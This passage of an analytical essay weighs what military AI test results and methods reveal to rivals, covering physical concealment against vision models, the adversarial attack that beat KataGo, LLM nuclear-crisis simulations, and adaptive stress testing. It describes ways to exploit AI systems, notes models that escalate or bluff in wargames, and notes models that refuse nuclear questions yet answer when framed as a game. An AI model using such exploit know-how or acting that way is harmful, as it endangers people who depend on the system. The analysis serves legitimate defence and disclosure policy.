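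The distance objection also depends on the mission. It is strong for surveillance aircraft and weaker for the Ukrainian drones that hand control to a vision model for the final approach, since they end up within a few metres of the target. But the model locks on from further away, and the view changes quickly at close range.

Zhang and colleagues also judged other attacks impractical. An enemy could alter the pixels before they reach the model, but only after breaking into the network, where it could do more destructive things. Radar reflectors seemed more plausible because they are cheap and portable. In a simulation, reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's accuracy score from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on examples with reflectors, it scored 56%. Reflectors also create bright spots in the image, which would prompt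 someone to look more closely.

### Why simpler concealment may work better

Parking a truck in a barn hides it from both the software and the analyst who checks the software's work, and it requires no knowledge of the model. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about radar jamming that can mislead both machines and people. An enemy that could mislead both would have no reason to use a method that fools only the machine.

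They made a version of this comparison with sound. Software that identifies speakers by voice was right 82% of the time on their Chinese recordings. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered this to 70%, while two crude ways of degrading the recording lowered it to 56% and 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the adversarial attack, which had been built to fool transcription software. That attack also failed when the team sent the recording over a radio link. But they noted that newer attacks on speech systems needed less knowledge and might be approaching practical use.

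Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that adversarial attacks overall pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, though they expected this might change. Their conclusion covers attacks that hide things, and they left decoys for future work. Decoys could well be the more serious problem. In the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, false targets drew Blue's fire, which at least suggests that armies find them useful.

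### The Marines and the cardboard box

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes how Marines beat a detector without any calculation. DARPA was developing the detector under its Squad X programme to warn infantry of people approaching. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, DARPA challenged them to reach and touch the robot without being detected.

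The DARPA robot detected none of the eight Marines who tried to fool it. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one walked along holding fir branches. According to Scharre, the system failed because it had learned to recognise people walking and had no examples of people doing any of this.

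The Marines knew what the system had learned because it had been trained on footage of them. A rival with the test record would have a similar advantage. It would need only a good idea of which postures and disguises nobody had filmed, not the model's parameters.

The story is weak evidence of the system's detection rate. Some of the Marines worked in pairs, so the eight approaches may not have been independent. Even if they were, zero detections in eight would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 31%. A human guard would have caught at least the two Marines under the box, who were giggling. DARPA told Business Insider that the system was an early prototype and that it exceeded expectations in the next experiment, in a far more challenging environment. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The cardboard box would probably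 be easy to add to the training data, but it is harder to list everything else a determined person might try.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed tyres laid over the wings and fuselages of bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukraine had recently acquired missiles that find their target by comparing an infrared image with stored ones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argued that Russia meant to confuse these missiles, although others had suggested that the tyres gave some physical protection against drones. An earlier article, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, said the tactic's effectiveness was unknown.

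The 2024 article presented a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. Moore had told the CSIS panel that when someone puts tyres on top of a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She was arguing that users should be able to retrain their models quickly, and in that passage she mentioned neither Russia nor missiles.

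Her remark is good evidence that tyres confuse some learned models that identify aircraft in overhead images, but weaker evidence of Russia's purpose. A missile that matches stored infrared images also works differently from a learned model that searches photographs, so a trick that works on one may fail on the other. She gave no failure rate, and her remark doesn't show that tyres ever caused a missile to miss.

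Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, Operation Spider's Web, might have shown whether tyres on an aircraft's wings confuse AI targeting, but the public accounts don't separate the AI's hits from the pilots'. The footage in The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) shows targeted aircraft with tyres on their wings. But according to The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025), Ukraine's security service said that its drones combined AI with manual control, and that some switched to AI after losing their signal. When a person was steering, there was no software for the tyres to confuse. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that the Ukrainians used old Russian planes in museums as training data.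 Software trained on these particular aircraft might be harder to mislead than the models Moore had in mind.

### Which findings would still help in the field

Findings that depend on fine detail carry over least well to longer distances. A printed pattern disappears once the camera is too far away to resolve it. A tree canopy covers the same share of a tank from any height if the viewing angle stays the same, so the tree-line finding should carry over much better to other altitudes. It might even become more useful to the opponent at higher altitudes, because the image contains fewer pixels of the tank.

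Weather can blur a patch, but it also lowers the detector's scores for ordinary vehicles. An opponent could use a failure in fog only while the fog lasted, and would have to be ready to move when it came. Concealment under a roof works on any day, so a finding about it is more dependable.

Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. In an invented example, a camera misses 60% of concealed vehicles, a radar misses 20%, and their failures are independent. If the system raises an alert when either sensor detects a vehicle, it misses 12%. If it requires both to detect the vehicle, it misses 68%, which is worse than the camera alone. A finding about the rule for combining sensors could therefore be more dangerous to disclose than a finding about either sensor.

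In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, though no one was trying to deceive its sensors. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Zhang and colleagues report that the software reclassified the woman at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. They conclude that a simple majority vote among sensors may not be enough, because the same unusual object can confuse several at once. An opponent would learn more from a finding like this than from a list of objects the camera misses.

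A new model is the hardest change to judge. The transfer results suggest that an adversarial pattern may keep some of its effect, especially if the army trains the new model on similar images, but the opponent couldn't know how much without testing it. Failures caused by gaps in the training data are easier to predict. If the developers add no images of tanks in shade at sunrise, the new model will probably fail there too, whatever its architecture. The finding stops being useful once the new model has learned from such images, but an opponent may not be able to tell from outside whether it has.

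## Decision failures and whether an opponent can reproduce them

Software can also make bad decisions from correct information. Suppose the army with the drone buys a planning aid that reads the drone's reports and recommends where to send reserves. Testers notice that it usually recommends wherever enemy supply trucks are gathering, even when other signs point elsewhere. The trucks are real, and the drone labels them correctly. A rival that learned of this pattern could draw the reserves to the wrong place by gathering trucks where it did not intend to attack.

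The rival would exploit the planning aid by driving trucks around, and would need no printed pattern or knowledge of the drone's camera. Armies move trucks every day, so the other side might never notice an attack. Better training images wouldn't help, because nothing was wrong with the images.

An adversarial policy is a strategy built to make one particular opponent perform badly. Unlike an adversarial example, it uses only actions open to any participant and relies on how the opposing model responds. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Adam Gleave and colleagues with introducing the idea. In 2020 they demonstrated it on simulated humanoids, which performed worse than people and so may have lost just because they weren't very good. Attacking a system much better than any human was a harder test.

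### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo then searches ahead from those moves. The number of visits is roughly the number of positions it considers before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

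In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but they could not see its parameters. This gray-box access lies between the white-box and black-box cases described for image models. KataGo did not learn during the attack, and the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player.

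The adversary trained against KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random parameters and played early, weaker versions of KataGo before the strongest one.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

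The team repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. The adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This cyclic attack, named after the ring, won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. Against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, it won 97.3%. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The attack took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

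The adversary itself is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and in over 2,300 public games on an online Go server it earned roughly a beginner's rank. It wins only because it has learned KataGo's mistakes. Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the share of games that an opponent using strategy $\sigma$ wins against program $\pi$, and $v$ is the share it would win if both sides played perfectly. If the players take each colour equally often, $v$ is 0.5, so the 97.3% result means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a possible 0.5. The formula resembles the worst-condition failure rate $\max p(c)$, except that the opponent chooses a whole course of play instead of a single condition.

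A high win rate against ordinary opponents is little evidence of how many decision failures an opponent could reproduce. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people and strong programs, from perfect play, which picks the best move in every legal position. The researchers can check for perfect play only because the two games they study, Connect Four and Chomp, are small enough for a computer to solve exactly. Nobody can solve Go exactly, let alone a military campaign.

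### What a person learned from the game records

The researchers also tried the adversary on two other superhuman Go programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Any wins are notable because even the best human players almost never beat these programs. But a 6% chance of winning is too low for an army to plan around. The adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies, and the other two programs often played different moves.

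Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, had much more success after he studied records of the adversary's games and learned to play the ring attack without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games on the server against the strongest KataGo bot then available, which people outside the team ran. With so few games, his true win rate could be as low as about 68%. But he won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would normally make a human professional nearly unbeatable. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

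The adversary's responses were tuned to KataGo, but Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack, so he could adjust when a program replied unexpectedly and still build the ring. Other people later used the ring attack successfully against several more Go programs. A weakness found in KataGo, which anyone could study, was therefore also present in Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public.

The most important result for disclosure is that the weakness was much harder to find than to learn. Hobbyists and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited it. Finding it took the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Afterwards, a skilled person could learn it by reading game records, which are similar to what a red team would write down. A sentence such as "it fails to protect large rings of its own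 stones" would have given an expert most of the useful information.

### Three defences and the attacks that broke them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. After further training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

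*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) retested this defence after KataGo had practised for longer, and also tested two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original design caused the weakness.

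| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
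| Vision transformer | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. This attack does not use a ring. The vision transformer's figure in the last column is large because that program had relatively little training, so the compute used to attack it was not small in comparison.

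The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. After nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly every attacker it had practised against. But it had learned to resist particular rings rather than rings in general, even though the rings look much alike to people. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time, often just by capturing the small group inside the ring. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

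The vision transformer's failure suggests that network design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never see a strategy it wouldn't use. If they are right, a test record that named self-play as the cause would help an opponent more than one that described only the ring, because the opponent would know which other systems to try.

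### Later experiments with smaller games

More recent work applies similar attacks to smaller systems. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), an adversary plays chess against a model that has learned to predict the next move. The adversary makes only legal moves but tries to reach a position where the model replies with an illegal one.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an opponent that removes some of the other player's options, in small poker games and elsewhere. Removing carefully chosen options did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The victims did not recover with more training, and the attack also worked against other programs. An enemy who destroys a bridge or jams a radio also removes options, but even a small battle has far more possible states than the larger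 poker game.

People can sometimes find such weaknesses without a computer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fighting game in which trained programs could defend against human attacks, but people beat them fairly consistently by crouching defensively and timing low kicks. Programs trained against a varied population of opponents were harder to exploit than one trained alone, which supports Tseng and colleagues' suspicion about self-play.

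### Language models in planning and wargames

Armed forces are more likely to seek advice from a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that answers in ordinary language, than from a program like KataGo. The US Army's COA-GPT, for instance, drafts possible courses of action for a commander. Researchers have begun recording the decisions such models make in simulated crises.

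In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed state. Every turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal of intent and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack.

Nine games had no deadline and twelve did. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it escalated much more readily and won 75%. Claude's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one. These percentages are rough because each is based on four to eight games. No model made concessions or withdrew, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

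Governments often set deadlines for each other, so an opponent could recreate this condition with an ultimatum. An opponent would want to set one when facing Claude but avoid it when facing GPT-5.2. However, in Payne's games the deadline was part of the scenario, so the results don't show what happens when a player imposes one as a tactic.

Other tests look at how models cope with poor information. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 battle scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The researchers hid between 20% and 80% of the tactical information, or added contradictory reports from seemingly credible sources. The models' decisions became much worse as more information was hidden. They also performed poorly in complex terrain and when one side greatly outnumbered the other. Models small enough to run on field equipment broke the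 laws of war at rates approaching 70%.

An opponent can create several of these conditions by jamming or destroying sensors, spreading conflicting reports and choosing to fight in the mountains. It would probably do more damage than the test did, because it could choose which facts to hide. But the same conditions also confuse human staff, so the army would have to compare the two before concluding that the model had a special weakness.

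Some measured biases depend on the wording of the question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios and cites earlier work in which rewording or rerunning a crisis prompt changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixes nine rounds of history between two invented countries and varies only the language of the prompt before the last decision. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part when it was a move in an academic game. A test record might therefore describe how a model behaves in games rather than how it would advise a general.

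Tests have also produced conflicting evidence about how adversarial the models are. Payne's models bluffed and reasoned about how to exploit their rivals. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations and found that the models mostly justified their choices on grounds of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. Their choices resembled people's at first but diverged in later rounds. The two studies used different models and scenarios, and either difference could explain the contrast. An opponent who had read only one of the studies might badly misjudge the model it faced.

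### Could an opponent trigger these biases on purpose?

Most of these tests vary a scenario or its wording and record the model's answer. They don't include an opponent that, like the Go adversary, searches for the behavior that leads the model to its worst decisions. The evidence that rivals could trigger a language model's biases is therefore indirect.

Outsiders who can type into a language model can make it misbehave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that identified over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial or public use. It adds that developers have made such attacks much more laborious, which is similar to the result in Go. But a rival cannot normally type into another army's planning aid. It can only issue statements, move forces and send messages it expects the other side to intercept,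 and hope that these end up in the prompt.

Some biases are much easier for an opponent to induce than others. The army's own staff choose how to word their questions, so a weakness to rewording looks almost random from outside. An opponent can more easily trigger a tendency to treat every deadline as a reason to escalate, or to trust the most recent report, because it controls those inputs. Even then, if the system's answer changes each time someone reruns the same prompt, the opponent can at best make the error more likely.

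To exploit a failure, an opponent also has to want it to happen. A model that escalates to nuclear use under pressure is dangerous to everyone, including the state that applied the pressure, so a rival would usually read such a finding as a warning. But a rival could exploit excessive caution by taking territory in steps too small to prompt a response. A record of over-escalation may therefore be safer to share than a record of passivity. However, a state might provoke an overreaction to turn the other side's allies against it.

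CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* recommends testing models for tendencies such as over-aggression before the Pentagon relies on them. It found that only about 2% of studies proposing new AI benchmarks concern defence. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 relevant ones on AI in foreign policy. Much of the record that a rival might want is therefore not public for now, and may not exist.

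### Which parts of the Go result carry over to war

Go has fixed rules, so a ring of stones that the program KataGo fails to protect today will be just as vulnerable tomorrow. In war, an army can change its orders, equipment or aims, and a trick may stop working even if the software stays the same. Pozniak and Sania point out that even the institutions that enforce the rules of foreign policy can dissolve. Such changes make an exploit less reliable, but they also make defence harder. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because an attacker there has a limited set of moves, and the three defences they tested still failed. An army's opponent has many more options, and the army can't practise against them all.

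Of the adversary's advantages, a rival is least likely to have unlimited practice. The adversary could play KataGo any number of times, whereas a rival may meet a planning aid only in a crisis. If the army built its aid on a commercial language model, the rival could practise on the commercial version, though the army's own data and instructions might make the aid behave differently. The rival could also obtain the test record and learn from it, as Pelrine did from the game records.

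Both Go players see the whole board, so the adversary always knows whether its trap is working. A rival trying to trap a planning aid would have to guess this from the other army's behaviour, as with the hidden tanks. But hidden information doesn't make the software robust. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) found that in small card games where players can't see everything, programs trained by ordinary self-play remained exploitable when good strategies were hard to discover.

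In war, a person also usually decides whether to act on the software's output. An amateur would have saved KataGo's ring, so a human check could have prevented most of those losses. A staff officer may find a model's mistakes harder to catch, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare with and the model's confidence may not show whether it is right. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% while it was losing its stones.

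KataGo's win rates therefore can't serve as estimates for military systems. But the experiments are good evidence that a system can outperform every human and still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit, and that fixing one version of the weakness may leave others. The human games are also evidence that a weakness simple enough to explain in a sentence can be exploited in systems that nobody tested. An army deciding what to disclose about a planning aid should worry more about an analyst's note explaining its odd decisions than about long logs of them.

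## Whether sharing test methods reveals as much as sharing results

An army that shares its test methods but keeps all its findings secret may still reveal something about a weapon, because not all methods concern testing in general. Testers use the word "method" for anything from a page of general advice to a file of numbers they adjusted over years of work on one drone. A rival would learn almost nothing about the drone from the advice but might learn a great deal from the file.

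### Five kinds of test method

| Kind of method | Example from the drone programme | What a reader learns about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| General procedure | Fly test passes at dawn and employ a red team | Almost nothing |
| Search algorithm | A program that looks for conditions in which a vision model fails | Nothing, unless the reader can run the drone's model |
| Attack library | Software with standard ways of making an image model err | Little beyond the types of attack the army worries about |
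| Scenario list | Several hundred scenes, with the light, weather, terrain and number of passes for each | Where testers looked, and often where they found trouble |
| Settings tuned to one system | Starting points for the search, pass marks and warning thresholds | Sometimes the finding itself |

The table ranks methods by what a reader could learn about the tested system, not by how much they would help an attacker. An attack library contains no findings about the drone, but a rival without its own could use it against the drone. DARPA calls a scalable toolkit a key output of SABER, its secret red-team programme, and the secrecy keeps both the toolkit and the results from rivals.

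### How automated failure search works

Testers can't fly a drone in every combination of light, weather and terrain, so they can have a computer search for the combinations in which it fails. This automated failure search uses a simulator to model the system under test and its surroundings. A failure criterion defines what counts as a failure, such as the drone having a tank in view for ten seconds without labelling it. An optimiser then changes the surroundings from run to run, using the outcome of each run to choose the next, until it finds runs that meet the criterion.

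Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system will fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find the most likely ways for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to allow a near mid-air collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the steps. The optimiser chooses an action for the environment, such as a turn by the other aircraft. The simulator applies the action, runs the tested system's response, and returns the action's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred.

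The optimiser learns from a reward, which in simplified form is

$$r = \begin{cases} \log P(a \mid s) & \text{while the run continues} \\ 0 & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -\alpha - \beta f(s) & \text{if time runs out first} \end{cases}$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability of environment action $a$ in situation $s$. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), $\alpha$ is a constant penalty for runs that don't end in failure, and the optional term $\beta f(s)$ distinguishes among those runs, for example by penalising a near miss less than other runs without a failure. The sum of the log probabilities is the log of their product, so if $\alpha$ is large enough, the most probable run that ends in failure has the highest total.

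In an invented example, the drone loses track of a tank in two simulated runs. The first requires sudden fog, glare and a gust, each with a probability of 0.1, so the run has a probability of 0.001 and scores about −6.9. In the second, the tank drives into tree shade, which has a probability of 0.1 and scores about −2.3. The search ranks the second run higher, and engineers would want to repair that failure first.

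An opponent cares how hard a condition is to produce, not how often it occurs naturally, so they would have to change the search program's reward but could keep the same simulator and optimiser. An army that shares a search program written to prevent accidents is therefore also sharing most of a program for finding failures an opponent can induce.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft to self-driving cars, with separate components so that any manufacturer can test its own sensors or decision software in simulation. Lee also describes a differential version, which finds failures that occur in one system but not in another. An army, or a rival that held both versions, could use it to check whether a software update had introduced new weaknesses.

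### What a rival needs before it can use the search

A rival can read all of these papers, but to use them against the drone it must also run the drone's model or something very like it. Although Lee's method requires no knowledge of a system's internals, the optimiser still needs data on how the system responds over many runs.

A rival's surest way to find the system's failures is to get hold of the system. If the army exports the drone or loses one in working order, the rival may be able to run the real model in its own simulator. It would then need little else from the army, and keeping the search algorithm secret would at most slow the rival down.

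Without the real model, the rival could search a surrogate for failures, but those failures may not occur in the drone. Suppose the search finds 20 failures, 5 of which also occur in the drone. The rival doesn't know which 5, so a failure picked at random has a 25% chance of working. Suppose the rival also obtains the army's scenario list, and 8 of the 20 conditions appear on it, including all 5 that work. A random pick from those 8 has a 62.5% chance of working. A real list would rarely overlap so neatly, but a rival can still get close to a test result by combining two methods that contain no results.

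The simulated surroundings matter too. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, found failures in a crude simulator and then adapted them to a detailed one. This took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start. A rival could save effort in the same way, and it probably knows its own tanks and terrain better than the army does. But it would still lack an accurate copy of the drone's model, and more detailed surroundings wouldn't make up for that.

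SABER will vary its red team's access, so it may provide better evidence on how much access matters for real vehicles. At the most restricted level, which DARPA calls "hidden-box", the team presumably can't query the model. The government may supply a surrogate model, but DARPA told bidders to be ready to use their own. According to DARPA's call for proposals, nobody will give the team model weights or database credentials before an attack, so it must obtain them itself or do without.

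### When a method contains the finding

Testers with a limited number of flights have to decide how many to spend on each condition. If they want the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate, a standard statistical rule, called Neyman allocation, makes the number of passes in condition $c$ proportional to

$$q(c)\sqrt{p(c)\,(1-p(c))}$$

where $q(c)$ is the condition's share of ordinary occasions and $p(c)$ is the failure rate that testers expect from earlier trials. They spend more passes on common conditions and on those where the outcome is hard to predict. Applied to the four invented conditions from the earlier vehicle-detection example, the rule divides 1,000 passes as follows.

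| Condition | Share of occasions | Passes | Passes per percentage point of occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 70% | 529 | 7.6 |
| Rain | 15% | 177 | 11.8 |
| Smoke | 10% | 162 | 16.2 |
| Partial concealment | 5% | 132 | 26.4 |

Although concealment gets the fewest passes, a reader who knows how often each condition occurs can see that it gets about 3.5 times as many as a clear view, relative to how common it is. If the reader guesses that the model misses 2% of vehicles in clear view, the rule implies a failure rate under concealment of either about 40% or about 60%, and the true figure in the example is 60%. A rival can therefore narrow down the army's most dangerous test result from a published plan that contains no results.

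Real test plans don't follow the statistical rule exactly. Testers may fly more passes in snow because a failure there would kill more people, because a contract requires it, or because the range was available in January. An army could also pad its list to mislead a reader. But testers who deliberately look for failures, as the Pentagon's guidebook recommends, will tend to return to the conditions where they found some, which makes the list more lopsided than the rule would.

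How much a test plan reveals also depends on when testers wrote it. A plan from before the first trial reflects what they feared, which may be no more than any experienced officer would guess. It can still expose a weakness if they based it on the developers' data card, which describes what the training images lacked. Later versions incorporate what the testers learned. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a presentation by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, advises testers to revise their metrics constantly because the ones they start with will be wrong. It also recommends using test results to set priorities for collecting and labelling data, so even a list of images the army wants to buy could point to a gap in the training data.

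Pass marks can reveal a finding in the same way. Suppose the drone passes a test if it places a vehicle within 10 metres of its true position, except over snow, where the limit is 60 metres. A reader would suspect that the drone can't locate vehicles accurately in snow and that the army accepted that. The reader might be wrong, because the army may not need precise positions there. Still, an exception written into one system's requirements is much more informative than a 10-metre limit that applies to every drone the army buys.

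Sharing the settings of an automated search calls for the same caution. A reward for near misses between aircraft is generic, but a reward for a low sun would show where the testers expect the model to fail. Critical states that domain experts supply to guide a search can also reveal this, so an army could publish the algorithm and keep the experts' list secret.

### What the Pentagon has already published

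DARPA (2021) announced the release of tools from the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. Armory is a testbed for testing defences against known attacks. It relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library for defending and testing models against adversarial examples, corrupted training data and attempts to extract the model or information about its training data. APRICOT is a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors. Users can install a later version of Armory, *Armory-library*, with a single command.

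GARD's managers also published failures. Google Research contributed "test dummies", defences that represent common ideas in the field and that the researchers know to be broken. Users practise by finding out why they fail. Publishing these faults exposes no fielded weapon, because the dummies exist only for training.

Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, compared its approach to cryptography, where open attempts to break systems have improved the technology. In the Open Source Initiative podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, he gave other reasons for this openness, including that he wanted people to have defences before large-scale attacks began. He worried about civilian systems as well as military ones, since an adversary that could crash self-driving cars could paralyse a city. Because countries buy each other's software, he thought safe American software would be of limited use alongside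 vulnerable foreign software. He expected attackers to get around each new defence, and hoped a shared toolbox would let developers distribute the next one quickly.

The cryptography comparison supports publishing algorithms better than it supports publishing findings. Cryptographers can discuss a cipher openly because its security depends on a short secret key, which users can replace in moments. A vision model has no such key. An army can keep its parameters secret, but in RAND's experiment secrecy gave little protection, and keeping spare models did not help. If a published general attack works on a fielded model, engineers may need months to gather new data and retrain it.

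The Pentagon's testers use some of the same software through CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's 2024 presentation lists 11 tools, 5 of them marked as existing open-source software, including ART and Armory. JATIC began with image classification and object detection. It covers only the testing of AI models, because model-testing tools work across many missions and systems, whereas later stages of testing require specialised knowledge. The tools' wide applicability is also a fair reason to think they are safe to release, since software that works on any detector contains very little about a particular one.

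CDAO said it built JATIC because many Pentagon testers lacked expertise in AI, existing tools did not scale easily across the department's varied environments, and few tools imitated realistic operating conditions. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* describes JATIC as serving industry and universities as well as military programmes, but in 2024 the online repository accepted only people with military, government or affiliated research-centre email addresses.

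Some contractors release their test software more widely. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the company published two toolkits that other developers can freely use and modify. XAITK highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. NRTK imitates the effects of real sensors and conditions on images, so that testers can see when a model starts to fail. Kitware also holds a SABER contract, so it gives away general test software while the government controls what the company learns by attacking particular vehicles.

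### What further sharing would add

A rival gains nothing if an army gives it a copy of ART, because it can already download one. *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* (Léveillé, 2019) takes this argument much further, urging the Pentagon to release algorithms and even selected military data. In a 2017 image-recognition contest, 29 of 38 entries were more than 95% accurate. In a contest to fool image classifiers, the top five of 91 entries all scored between 75% and 78%. Léveillé inferred that a secretive team would be unlikely to do much better than the public research community. A rival would therefore gain little from American algorithms, and attacks designed against them would not be much better than public ones.

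The contests are reasonable evidence about general algorithms but weak evidence about a test plan for a particular drone. Every entrant worked on the same problem with broadly the same information, whereas a rival with the drone's scenario list would know something its competitors didn't. Léveillé also accepts that the Pentagon must hide how it intends to use a technology, and considers this more important than hiding technical details. A scenario list can expose both. If half the scenes show snowy airfields, a rival learns where the army expects to fight as well as what worries its testers.

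Sharing practical experience could improve a rival's safety more than sharing software would. CDAO's main problems included inexperienced testers, and a rival's armed forces may have them too. Advice on keeping test images separate from training images, or on how to report a rare failure, would help the rival's testers catch dangerous faults without revealing anything about the army's drone. The advice would also help the rival field better drones, a drawback Horowitz and Scharre accepted for any measure of this kind.

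A rival could gain more from shared test methods when they apply to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes between test methods that are usable now, methods that nobody has yet validated for agents, and gaps for which no candidate method exists. If a state filled one of those gaps and shared its solution, it would improve both the rival's safety and its competence more than it would by sharing a method that was already public.

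Rivals could also borrow the idea behind GARD's test dummies by testing the same public model and comparing the weaknesses their methods found. Neither side would have to expose a fielded system, though each might hold back its best techniques. They would have to choose the model carefully, because its weaknesses might transfer to a military model trained on similar images.

### Why researchers treat evaluation as a sensitive subject

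*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas by whether cooperation might advance AI capabilities worldwide, help one rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. It rates research on verification (checking claims about AI systems) and the writing of shared protocols as less challenging for rivals than building shared infrastructure or developing evaluations, though it does not conclude that rivals should avoid the latter two.

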